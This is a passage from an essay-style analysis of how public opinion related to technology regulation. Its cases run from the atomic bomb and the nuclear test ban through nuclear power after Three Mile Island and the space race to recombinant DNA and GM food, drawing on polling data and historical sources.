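The survey also provides a direct but limited test of whether people who feel overwhelmed by technology want it regulated. La Porte and Metlay identified 303 respondents whose education, voting record and jobs made them likely to take part in politics over technology. In this group, people who found life too complicated or wanted to go back to nature were somewhat more likely to favour regulation, but the correlation was no more than 0.3. Feeling overwhelmed therefore accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the group's views on regulation.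 Other respondents' opinions were so weakly related to one another that La Porte and Metlay concluded the subject was not salient to them.

Questions about specific proposals worked better. Respondents rated their support for or opposition to twelve future technologies on a scale from +3 to −3. Fast urban trains came first at 1.83, followed by solar power beamed from satellites at 1.42. Space travel, genetic engineering and computer data banks came last, all with negative scores. Novelty does not explain this order, because nobody had built a solar power satellite, while government and business were already using computers to store records.

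People's confidence that a technology would bring benefits predicted their support for it, as did, less strongly, their confidence that it would do harm. La Porte and Metlay also asked respondents how much each technology would change their own lives and other people's. In most cases those answers made little or no difference to support, and where they did, the effect was less than a third as strong as that of expected benefits and harms. This is some of the most direct evidence against the speed explanation, because expecting a large change was not in itself a reason to oppose a technology.

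*Public attitudes toward present and future technologies* (La Porte and Metlay, 1974) describes a second survey, conducted in spring 1974, which reached 472 of the original respondents and 316 new ones. The ranking of technologies had barely changed, but most had lost support. Data banks, for example, fell from −0.79 to −1.38. Only the two energy technologies gained support, after a winter of fuel shortages had made their benefits obvious.

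Congress passed the Privacy Act at the end of that year, restricting what federal agencies could do with their records on individuals. So the most unpopular of the twelve technologies got a law, though Watergate had given legislators a separate reason to distrust government files. The act largely did not regulate private companies' data banks.

People's views on who should be in charge help explain why those who want technology controlled might not support regulation. Respondents considered eight possible decision-makers for each of six technologies. Few wanted "no one" in control. For all six, they said the public had the least influence and should have the most. They trusted technical experts, wanted business leaders kept out, and welcomed top government leaders only in decisions about space. Someone with these views could want data banks strictly controlled and still distrust a new federal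 agency created to do it.

### Support for regulation in five European countries

Half a century later, Kuo and Gallego (2023), in *Public Support for technology regulation*, asked whether the people most exposed to technological change are the ones who want it restrained. In March and April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, they surveyed 3,500 people in each of Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and Poland. Respondents judged six policies, such as making it harder for firms to adopt machines that cut jobs, regulating platforms like Uber more strictly and taxing large online retailers.

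People generally supported more regulation. Those in the occupations most threatened by technology were no more supportive than others, and age, education and employment status predicted little. People who felt threatened were somewhat more supportive, whether or not their jobs were actually at risk. This supports a version of the speed argument that depends on perception, and it makes a list of vulnerable occupations a poor basis for forecasting demand for regulation. Support for "regulating technology" also covered more than one attitude, as views on large technology companies and on monitoring at work were partly separate.

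Kuo and Gallego also included a survey experiment in their questionnaire. One group saw only the policies. A second group read that each policy would protect workers or small businesses, a third read that it could slow growth, raise prices or worsen service, and a fourth read both arguments. The argument about protection raised support slightly, but the argument about drawbacks lowered it by more, so people who read both were less supportive than people who read neither. The results were similar in all five countries.

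Most polls on regulating technology, like the questions put to the first group, describe a proposal without mentioning its drawbacks. In an actual legislative fight, the affected companies will publicize those drawbacks, and this evidence suggests that some of the majority will then stop supporting the proposal, much as Downs described in the third stage of his cycle.

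## The atomic and space ages

Kuo and Gallego's respondents judged proposals that no legislature was about to vote on. After 1945, Americans lived through real decisions about atomic weapons, test fallout, nuclear power stations and spacecraft. Pollsters questioned them throughout, so their answers can be compared with what their government did and when.

### From Hiroshima to the Atomic Energy Act

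The United States had built the atomic bomb in secret, and the news of Hiroshima made it public overnight. In national surveys conducted in two rounds in the summer of 1946, Eberhart (1947) found that 98 per cent of Americans had heard of the bomb, including people who had never heard of the United Nations. Between the two rounds, the Navy exploded two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, with reporters watching. Many people were surprised that so few ships sank, but they still regarded the bomb as unlike any other weapon.

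Half of those surveyed said they were not at all worried about the bomb, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Most of the unworried gave reasons that would apply to any distant problem, such as that they could do nothing about it or that it was a matter for the government and the scientists. "I let the government worry about it," one said. Few of them thought the bomb harmless. About two weeks after the attacks on Japan, Gallup had found that 85 per cent approved of them.

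People had firmer views on who should hold the bomb. Graham's doctoral thesis, *The Politics of Failure* (1989), which reviews more than 500 surveys, traces a question that Gallup asked four times with small changes in wording.

| Who should control the secret of making atomic bombs? | Aug 1945 | Oct 1945 | Apr 1946 | Oct 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | 73% | 64% | 68% | 75% |
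| United Nations Security Council | 19% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| No opinion | 8% | 12% | 7% | 7% |

Yet in early 1946 a majority also favoured international control of atomic energy, even if the United States had to stop making bombs and destroy those it had. That July, 77 per cent thought an international organisation should be able to punish people who tried to make atomic weapons. Eberhart's interviews help explain the contradiction. Most people who opposed United Nations control of the bomb took it to mean giving the secret to foreign countries. Many of them also expected those countries to develop a bomb fairly soon, without seeing that this weakened the case for secrecy.

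Americans' willingness to give up the bomb did not last. Time reported that the share who wanted the country to keep making bombs had risen from 61 per cent in May 1946 to 70 per cent, even though fewer people than in 1945 thought developing the bomb had been a good idea. Americans wanted the technology closely guarded but did not want their own country to slow its development.

In the autumn of 1945 Truman proposed to let private companies develop atomic energy under government licence, according to Time. The War Department's May–Johnson bill would have let military officers help run the programme and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from the wartime laboratories feared that the army would stifle research. They formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists and lobbied against the bill in Washington. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put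 civilians in charge. After news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, senators tightened the McMahon bill's secrecy rules and gave the military a formal advisory role. Truman signed the bill into law as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August.

The act put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of the government monopoly. It also restricted information about making or using fissile material, no matter who had discovered it. The scientists had won civilian control, but their dispute with the army had mostly been about who should run the monopoly, and hardly anyone had proposed doing without one. There was no established industry to oppose the monopoly, and Congress had to replace the wartime arrangements.

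Most of the polls Graham collected for these years concern international control, so they are only indirect evidence about this law. Public insistence on secrecy made a state monopoly easy to defend, but there is little sign that it shaped the law's details, which scientists, military officers and senators fought out among themselves.

Interests and institutions therefore explain the act best. The explanation based on the character of the risk also predicts a strict law even without an accident, but it requires a frightened public, and most people were calm. The speed explanation fits worst, because the majority in favor of making more bombs grew as people became more familiar with the bomb.

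### Fallout and the test ban

In 1954 the bomb began to affect people who were nowhere near a war. On 1 March the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini that spread radioactive ash over some 7,000 square miles of ocean. The ash fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat about 85 miles away. Its crew fell ill and one man died. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and that strontium-90, a radioactive by-product of the explosions, turned up in wheat and milk in 1959. That year the *Saturday Evening Post* ran a two-part feature called "Fallout: The Silent Killer".

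Pollsters sometimes asked whether the United States should stop nuclear testing, and at other times whether it and the Soviet Union should both stop. The results seem to swing wildly unless one separates the two questions.

| Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| April 1954 | Should the US go ahead with hydrogen bomb tests? | 71% yes |
| 1955 and 1956 | Should the US stop its hydrogen bomb tests? | 80% no, 15% yes |
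| Late 1959 | Should the temporary US–Soviet halt continue? | 77% yes |
| March 1960 (Minnesota) | Should the US start testing again this year? | 51% poor idea, 28% good idea |
| September 1961 (Minnesota) | Do you approve of the US resuming tests after the Soviet Union did? | 89% yes |
| August 1963 | Should the Senate approve the test ban treaty? (people who had heard of it) | 63% yes, 17% no |

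The surveys of 1955 and 1956 show how most people could oppose stopping American tests yet support a mutual ban. Of the 80 per cent who opposed stopping American tests, 62 per cent said it would be a good idea for all countries to stop, which is about 50 per cent of the whole sample. Graham adds the 15 per cent who wanted the United States to stop in any case, making a 65 per cent majority for a mutual ban. The majority existed before the presidential candidate Adlai Stevenson raised the issue in 1956, and before the main campaign group did.

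That group was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), founded in 1957. One of its advertisements showed Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known baby doctor, frowning at a little girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried". In May 1960 thousands attended its rally at Madison Square Garden in New York. Boyer has no doubt that the campaign increased opposition to testing.

Graham thinks historians have exaggerated fallout's role. Between 1955 and 1961 the share of Americans who could say something accurate about fallout rose from 17 to 56 per cent, but support for testing did not fall accordingly. In surveys from 1958 to 1963, only about 10 to 20 per cent of the public gave fallout as a reason to stop testing or sign a treaty. When pollsters asked open questions about the most important problem or election issue, at most 5 per cent named nuclear tests. These surveys are good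 evidence that fallout was not a prominent concern for most people, but weaker evidence that it had little effect on their views, since people who said they wanted a treaty "for peace" may also have been worried about fallout in milk.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the superpowers close to war, the three countries agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground. The US Senate approved it on 24 September 1963. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* notes that France and China did not sign, and that China carried out the last atmospheric test in 1980.

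To ban nuclear tests, presidents needed Soviet agreement as well as public support. Graham says majority support helped Eisenhower overrule his military and atomic energy advisers and pursue a ban. He also blames campaigners for obscuring the much larger support for a mutual ban by urging the United States to stop testing by itself, which few people wanted. He says Kennedy learned how strong support for a mutual ban was only after deciding to seek a limited treaty.

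Graham concludes from this case and three others that public support below 50 per cent rarely moves decision-makers, support of 60 to 69 per cent can prevail over powerful officials, and support of 70 per cent or more "causes" the government to act. These cases do not test the rule, because he derived it from them. The rule is also little help in predicting when a government will act, because about two-thirds of the public supported a mutual ban for some eight years before there was one.

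Public concern about nuclear war fell after the treaty. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 only 16 per cent did. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, attracted 25 in 1964 and disbanded. Weapons research and deployment continued rapidly, but the tests were now underground. The technology's most visible by-product had disappeared, and public concern followed what people could see. Relations with the Soviet Union improved at the same time, so the treaty alone may not explain the decline.

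Fallout became an issue because people could neither see it nor choose whether to be exposed, its effects could take years to appear, and it reached children through their food. Visible harm poorly explains the timing of the treaty, which came nine years after the *Lucky Dragon* incident. The timing depended on interests and institutions, because two rival governments had to find terms that both could accept.

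### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

Congress loosened the state monopoly in 1954 with a new Atomic Energy Act that let private companies build and run reactors. The act required the AEC to promote the industry and to protect the public from it. Walker (2004) reports in *Three Mile Island*, a history sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that the technology was popular at first. In February 1956, 69 per cent of those questioned had "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community. In 1960, 64 per cent favoured using atomic power to make electricity and 6 per cent did not.

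The industry then grew much faster than before, and shrank just as abruptly.

| Years | Reactors that US utilities ordered |
|---|---|
| 1955–65 | 22 |
| 1966–68 | 68 |
| 1971 | 23 |
| 1972 | 39 |
| 1973 | 44 |
| 1975–78 | 11 |

People who lived near the new nuclear plants saw them being built, and others read about them. Environmentalists objected first to the warm water that the plants discharged into rivers and lakes, then to routine releases of radiation. By one estimate, print coverage of nuclear power grew by 400 per cent between 1972 and 1976.

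Regulation tightened during these years although no serious accident had affected the public, partly because manufacturers were selling reactors of up to 1,100 megawatts when they had operating experience only with units of 200 megawatts or less. Larger reactors raised new safety questions, above all whether emergency cooling would work if a core overheated. The rapid increase in size worried engineers and regulators before it worried most voters.

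The other part was institutional. The AEC and the congressional committee that oversaw it had both championed nuclear power, much as a policy monopoly would. Opponents took their case elsewhere:

- In 1971 Anthony Roisman, a lawyer for environmental groups, won a case over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. The court made the AEC examine environmental effects far more thoroughly, at every plant under construction or review.
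- The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of a few hundred members, challenged the AEC over emergency cooling in licensing hearings, and in late 1972 it recruited the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.
- James Schlesinger, who became the AEC's chairman in 1971, told the industry that the agency would act as a referee and would not fight its battles. He enlarged the regulatory staff.
- In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

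Critics had long complained about the AEC's double role, but President Nixon proposed the split mainly to reorganise energy policy after supplies ran short. Many companies supported it because they hoped for quicker licences. The House passed its version by 355 votes to 24, but that vote does not show that the public had turned against nuclear power.

The polls show no such revolt. In August 1975 the pollster Louis Harris found 63 per cent in favour of expanding nuclear power and 19 per cent against. Californians rejected a proposal to restrict it by two to one in June 1976, and voters in six other states turned down similar measures that November. But in a Gallup poll in June 1976, 71 per cent thought it important to build more plants, while 40 per cent wanted existing plants to cut back until safety rules were stricter. At least 11 per cent of the sample must have held both views, so support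 for a technology is a poor measure of opposition to regulating it.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and part of its core melted. The film *The China Syndrome*, about a near-meltdown and a utility's attempt to cover it up, had opened twelve days earlier. The accident released little radiation, but an estimated 144,000 people left their homes (cited in Firebaugh, *Public Attitudes and Information on the Nuclear Option*, 1980).

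Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed more than 40 polls taken between April 1979 and January 1980. In Harris polls, the ratio of support to opposition for nuclear power had already fallen from three to one to two to one by October 1978. That month Harris also found, for the first time, a clear majority against a nuclear plant in the respondent's own community, by 56 to 35 per cent. The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 then reduced the lead of those who wanted more plants built.

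| Date | Harris: lead of those in favour of building more plants |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October–November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

Opinions about safety hardly changed. The share who called nuclear plants "not so safe" or dangerous rose from 28 per cent in October 1978 to 30 per cent in April 1979. Some people took the accident as proof that the safety systems worked, and others thought that only luck had prevented a catastrophe.

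Question wording affected opposition to new plants more than the accident did. Across twelve questions that linked new plants to safety, opposition varied by 40 points depending on how much reassurance the wording offered. A Roper poll in May 1979 shows support for regulation more clearly because it asked about particular rules. Firebaugh reports that 79 per cent wanted plants at least 50 miles from cities and 69 per cent wanted federal inspectors on site around the clock. Half wanted all plants closed until officials had reviewed and improved them, but only 14 per cent wanted them closed for good. Nobody can tell how much of this support the accident created without answers to the same questions from before it.

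Scholars disagree about how the accident affected opinion in the longer run. The abstract of *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a *Resources* review, states that support "did not erode". That is too strong, since supporters' lead had halved. Rosa (2001), in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, thinks the accident mattered more. He follows answers from 1974 to 1990 to a question about building more plants, and describes large majorities in favour before Three Mile Island, ambivalence after it, and firm opposition once the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, which draws on Rosa's analysis of 26 years of polls, reports that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, links this to the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and says that Chernobyl had little effect.

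Some of this disagreement arises because the sources cover different periods. The review stops nine months after the accident, when support was recovering, so it could not have detected a slower change. The conflict over Chernobyl is harder to resolve. If opponents were already a majority by 1986, the disaster may have entrenched opinion without changing it much. The evidence for a link with weapons is only a correlation in time, but the link is plausible because 39 per cent of Americans in 1975 believed that a power plant failure could cause a "massive nuclear explosion". *Nuclear reactions*, a review from the mid-1980s, points instead to trust in the industry, which had fallen to a record low after Three Mile Island.

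Reactions abroad suggest that the accident's effect varied by country. Resources found that opposition rose considerably in Canada and Sweden, barely changed in Japan and West Germany, and if anything fell in France, although 76 per cent of the French considered the accident serious or catastrophic.

The rules changed quickly. The NRC stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year. It then required better training for operators, clearer control rooms and, from 1980, emergency plans covering about ten miles around each plant. The industry set up its own institute to inspect plants and share lessons from past mistakes.

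Reactor orders, however, collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island. By late 1975, utilities had postponed 122 of 191 nuclear projects and cancelled nine. Rosa notes that no utility had ordered a reactor since 1978, the year before the accident. The main cause was the energy crisis of 1973. It raised utilities' fuel bills and worsened inflation, which made borrowing expensive, while a recession slowed the growth in demand for electricity. Utilities cut back on coal plants too, but they cut back more on nuclear plants because those cost more to build.

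Regulation added to the cost by adding time. Planning, building and starting a plant took about seven years in 1967 and ten to eleven by the end of the 1970s. Not all of that delay came from stricter rules, since the AEC also had too many applications and the plants were larger. Delay and high interest rates also made each other worse. Suppose that a utility spends its budget evenly over the whole period, so that it pays interest on the average dollar for half that time. With invented interest rates, the extra cost is roughly:

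| | 5% interest | 10% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Seven years | 1.05^3.5 − 1 = 19% | 1.10^3.5 − 1 = 40% |
| Ten years | 1.05^5 − 1 = 28% | 1.10^5 − 1 = 61% |

The extra cost rises by 42 percentage points. Delay alone accounts for 9 of them and higher borrowing costs alone for 21. The other 12 arise only because both happened together, so any division of them between regulators and bankers is arbitrary. Most of this table, along with the weak demand for electricity, is evidence against blaming the decline of nuclear power entirely on public fear.

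Interests and institutions explain most of the tightening of nuclear rules before 1979, when a small, determined opposition used courts and hearings against the wishes of the majority in polls. Nuclear power topped psychologists' lists of dreaded risks, which helps explain why some of the public listened to that opposition. The rules of 1979 and 1980 are consistent with a response to visible harm, because the accident drew attention to the danger. There is some evidence that the speed of change also mattered, since organised protest grew along with the industry. But most people still wanted more plants at the height of the boom, and a majority opposed them only after utilities had stopped ordering them.

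### Sputnik and the space race

The autumn of 1957 is a test of whether rapid, visible change is enough to make people want restraint. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched *Sputnik*, the first artificial satellite. Amateur radio operators picked up its signal, and people went outside at dawn and dusk to watch its rocket pass overhead. A month later a much heavier satellite carried a dog into orbit. In December the United States tried to launch its own satellite on a Vanguard rocket, which rose a few feet and exploded in front of television cameras. The share of American adults who had heard of space satellites rose from about half before *Sputnik* to roughly nine in ten within a year.

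Politicians and newspapers spoke of a national emergency, but the public was calmer. When Gallup polled people in Washington and Chicago that October, they were about evenly divided on whether *Sputnik* was a serious blow to American prestige. Most expected the United States to make the next great scientific advance. Two cities cannot represent the whole country, but the answers resemble those Eberhart recorded in 1946, when people recognised the importance of a new technology and left it to the authorities.

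The federal government responded to *Sputnik* mostly by spending money. Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings in November 1957 on why the country had fallen behind. Eisenhower doubted that *Sputnik* threatened national security and wanted to limit spending, but scientists, the armed services and Congress pressed for more. In July 1958 he signed the act that created NASA, a civilian space agency. In September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Educators had wanted federal money for years, and after *Sputnik* they could present it as defence spending.

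Congress funded the space programme even though most people polled opposed the spending. In May 1961, the month that Kennedy proposed a Moon landing, Gallup told people that a landing might cost $40 billion and asked whether they wanted that sum spent. Thirty-three per cent said yes and 58 per cent said no. These opponents objected to the price, and their answers are not evidence that they thought space technology was dangerous or moving too fast.

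Slowing American rocket development made little sense to people who feared that the Soviet Union would get ahead. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to an American city, and American restraint would not have stopped Soviet rockets. People had reasoned the same way about bomb tests, rejecting a halt by the United States alone but supporting a mutual one. Spaceflight also posed little obvious risk to people on the ground, unlike bomb tests, which put fallout in the milk that families drank.

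Governments did agree to binding mutual limits on their conduct in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from orbit and from the Moon, forbids countries to claim territory in space, and makes governments responsible for what their private companies do there. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to none. Popular pressure is an unlikely cause, given Boyer's evidence that nuclear concern was fading. Diplomats had worked on the principles at the United Nations since the late 1950s, and both superpowers could accept the ban on orbiting weapons with little military loss, because missiles on land and in submarines already did the same job.

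An explanation based on interests and institutions fits this treaty, as it fits the act of 1946. Governments controlled nearly all launches, and few companies had a space business to defend. The nature of the risk explains why the public did not ask for restraint. The period is also the clearest test of the idea that rapid change makes people want regulation, and the idea fails it. Change was fast and nearly everyone knew about it, but the main political argument was over how much faster the country should go.

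## Biotechnology and the early internet

The scientists doing genetic engineering were the first people to ask for it to slow down. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, warned him by phone that genes from a tumour virus could end up in bacteria that live in the human gut. Berg consulted colleagues, and in July 1974 he and other leading biologists publicly asked researchers everywhere to pause certain experiments until someone had assessed the danger. By then the work had not hurt anyone, and few people outside the laboratories knew about it.

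### Recombinant DNA from Asilomar to Congress

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts what followed. Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, during most of the controversy. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether and how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. They sorted the experiments by hazard and matched each class to a level of precaution. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, pressed for "biological containment", which meant using microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

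On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained how an injured person might sue the scientists and which government agencies might take over setting the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The next morning they voted to resume most of the work with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. The day after the meeting ended, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding.

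Public pressure played almost no part in this, and the public alarm came afterwards. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, newspapers that had paid little attention to recombinant DNA now ran scare headlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy held a hearing two months later. Fredrickson remembers the press as respectful, but he was describing the reporters who had sat through the whole meeting. A resident of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who later helped write the city's rules for private laboratories, told Cambridge Day (2026), a local news site, that people took the scientists' restraint as an admission that the research was dangerous. If so, the scientists' precautions caused some of the public's fear, although fear is usually thought to come first.

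People were also afraid that human beings would be redesigned, which the scientists had not been discussing. The Asilomar debate was about escaped bacteria. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, shows that the public often connected recombinant DNA with older predictions about redesigning human beings, as did the *New York Times* in 1975.

The NIH issued full guidelines in the summer of 1976. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the objections the NIH heard before issuing them. Some critics thought experiments were multiplying before anyone understood the risks, some pointed out that the guidelines would not bind privately funded laboratories, and others wanted more members of the public involved. Despite these objections, the NIH largely followed the scientific experts.

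That June, the Cambridge city council held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments. Mayor Al Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported that at a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that needed the two strictest levels of containment. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* adds that the council later extended the moratorium by three months.

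The council also appointed a review board of seven residents, including a clerk from a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. None of them had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months, heard both sides as a jury would, and agreed unanimously that the work should go ahead under a version of the NIH guidelines. The resulting law, the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology*, went further than the federal guidelines.

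*Asilomar Goes Underground* points out that Cambridge acted just as scientists seemed to be reaching agreement, and that it turned a question of national research policy into one of urban public health. In Baumgartner and Jones's theory, moves like this break up policy monopolies. The states of Maryland and New York passed their own laws, as did several other towns. The Cambridge rules did not drive the industry away. The biotechnology company Biogen opened a laboratory there in 1983, and about 130 companies now hold permits. The chairman of the city's biosafety committee credits the clear rules for this, though Harvard and MIT would have strongly attracted companies under any rules.

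Congress considered much stricter measures. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, counted 14 distinct bills on recombinant DNA between mid-1976 and the end of 1978, all of them from Democrats. None became law. Kennedy's bill would have set up a federal commission to license laboratories, sent out inspectors and fined scientists up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

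The bills were easier to drop because laboratories had been making recombinant DNA for several years without any accident or resulting illness. Meanwhile, the benefits were becoming concrete, and in 1978 scientists used the method to make human insulin.

Experts had also lowered their estimates of the risk. At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists concluded that *E. coli* K-12, the weakened gut bacterium used in most of the work, was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. Two British scientists had presented evidence for this at Asilomar, but Fredrickson says the debate there moved too quickly for people to absorb it.

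The scientists then used the new estimates to lobby. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported that some of those who had first raised the alarm now thought the research completely safe and were working to remove the harshest provisions from Kennedy's bill. They were unusually credible opponents because they had asked for restrictions when they thought them necessary. Harvard instead wanted a federal law that would override local ones like Cambridge's. The Harvard Crimson found that when an amendment weakened that part of a House bill, the university withdrew its support and a committee chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement.

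The reassuring evidence and the lobbying came at the same time, so there is no way to tell which did more to weaken the case for a statute. The NIH guidelines also weakened it. Nearly everyone in the debate accepted the guidelines as the safety standard, which left Congress arguing about enforcement and whether cities could set stricter rules. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978.

After becoming a political issue, recombinant DNA went at least part of the way back to being left alone. This does not fit the claim in *How Distrust is Driving Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the European Union* (Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer, 2024) that issues which become political very rarely do so. The paper divides the regulation of a new technology into five phases: laissez-faire, public awareness, politicisation, regulation and a final cooling-off.

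### What Americans knew and wanted in 1986

Spivak and colleagues suggest that the bills may have failed because the public did not demand them. The best survey on the subject came eight years later, in late 1986. The Harris firm interviewed 1,273 adults for *New Developments in Biotechnology* (1987), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress.

Only about a third of the Harris sample had heard or read a fair amount about genetic engineering, and only 19 per cent had heard of any danger from its products. Agres, in *U.S. Doesn't Know Beans About Genes*, reported another survey from around that time in which 39 per cent had not heard of genetic engineering at all. Even so, 52 per cent of the Harris sample thought its products were at least somewhat likely to pose a serious danger. Most of these people had heard of no particular risk, so they must have been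 reacting to the idea of the technology.

The study's chapter *The Future of Biotechnology* gives their views on policy.

| Opinion | Per cent who agreed |
|---|---|
| The potential danger is so great that strict regulations are necessary | 77 |
| People have greatly exaggerated the risks | 55 |
| Research should continue | 82 |
| Small outdoor experiments should go ahead | 82 |
| Companies should be free to use altered organisms on a large scale if the risk seems very small | 42 |

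At least 32 per cent must have agreed with both of the first two statements. Some people agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, but respondents could also have wanted the technology and wanted an official to check it first. Only 13 per cent would have left decisions about large-scale use to the company that made the product.

People were more wary of an unknown risk than a known one. Fifty-five per cent would have approved an organism that greatly increased farm production even if it carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out some local plants or fish. When the interviewer called the risk "unknown, but very remote", approval dropped to 46 per cent. This supports the idea that unfamiliarity makes people cautious regardless of the odds.

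A quarter of the survey's respondents thought science and technology were growing too fast, 27 per cent thought they were growing too slowly, and 43 per cent thought the rate was about right. In a separate question, 43 per cent wanted society to have more control over science and technology, so at least 18 per cent of the sample wanted more control without thinking that growth was too fast.

The share wanting more control had been 28 per cent in 1972 and 31 per cent in 1976. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a majority might want more regulation within a decade if the rise continued. Part of the rise, however, came from a fall in "not sure" answers, from 17 per cent in 1972 to 2 per cent in 1986. Among people who gave an opinion, the figures are:

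| Year | Wanted more control | Not sure | Wanted more control, of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 28% | 17% | 28 / 83 = 34% |
| 1976 | 31% | 14% | 31 / 86 = 36% |
| 1986 | 43% | 2% | 43 / 97 = 44% |

The rise shrinks from 15 points to about 10. Over roughly the same period, a falling share of people agreed that science makes life change too fast. Different organisations ran these surveys, so the comparison is rough, but people seem to have wanted more control even as they perceived change as less rapid.

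The survey also offers evidence on whether accidents turn people against technology in general, because it came after the space shuttle *Challenger* and the Chernobyl reactor had both exploded that year. Yet 62 per cent thought the benefits of innovation would outweigh the risks, slightly more than the 58 per cent in 1980.

That June the Reagan administration had decided that existing laws were enough for biotechnology and divided responsibility for regulating it among existing agencies. Three-quarters of the public said strict rules were necessary, but Congress passed no new statute. Most of the people who supported strict rules probably knew too little about biotechnology to notice the lack of a new law.

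### Genetically modified food in Europe and America

American farmers planted the first large commercial crops of genetically modified (GM) soybeans and maize in 1996, and that autumn ships carried part of the harvest to Europe. The United States and Europe received the same products from the same companies, but their laws had already begun to differ and soon differed much more.

| Year | European Union | United States |
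|---|---|---|
| 1990 | A directive requires official consent before anyone releases a GM organism | |
| 1992 | | The Food and Drug Administration decides to treat GM foods much like other foods |
| 1996 | Import of GM soybeans approved | First large harvest |
| 1997 | Novel foods need approval before sale | |
| 1998 | New approvals stop in October | |
| 1999 | Five governments declare that they will block approvals | |
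| 2001 | A stricter directive replaces the 1990 one | |
| 2003 | New rules require tracing and labels on food with more than 0.9 per cent GM content | |
| 2004 | Approvals resume | |
| 2015 | Member states may ban cultivation | |
| 2016 | | Congress requires disclosure on food labels |

Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, found in 1996 that between 54 and 83 per cent of Europeans thought biotechnology was useful, depending on the use, and between 36 and 74 per cent found it morally acceptable. Among people with a view, support for GM food fell between 1996 and 1999 from 67 to 47 per cent in Britain and from 54 to 35 per cent in France. In 2001, 71 per cent of Europeans said they did not want GM food.

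American opinion was less distinctive than American law. In 2001 a poll for the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology found that 58 per cent of Americans opposed bringing GM foods into the food supply and 26 per cent favoured it. In an ABC News poll the same year, 93 per cent wanted the government to require labels. Congress passed a labelling law 15 years later. The two publics differed most in how much attention they paid to the issue. Fewer than half of Americans had heard much about GM food, and many of those who opposed its introduction had been eating it for years without knowing.

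The usual explanation for Europe's hostility is mad cow disease. On 20 March 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government announced that infected cattle had probably given people a fatal brain disease. *The Political Economy of Controversial Technologies* (Hochman, Graff and Zilberman, 2012) lists this crisis among the influences on European attitudes, along with low confidence in food regulators, heavy press coverage and campaigns by environmental and consumer groups.

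They model public trust in a technology as a stock of "goodwill", *G*, which runs from 0 to 1. Information adds to the stock and forgetting reduces it. In a simplified form,

change in G = m(1 − G) − δG,

where m is the flow of favourable information, weighted by how far people believe it, and δ is the rate at which they forget. Goodwill settles where the two terms balance, at G = m / (m + δ). Suppose that δ is 0.1. If m is 0.3, goodwill settles at 0.75. If people discount two-thirds of what they hear because they no longer trust the regulator, m falls to 0.1 and goodwill settles at 0.5, although the technology and the evidence for its safety are the same.

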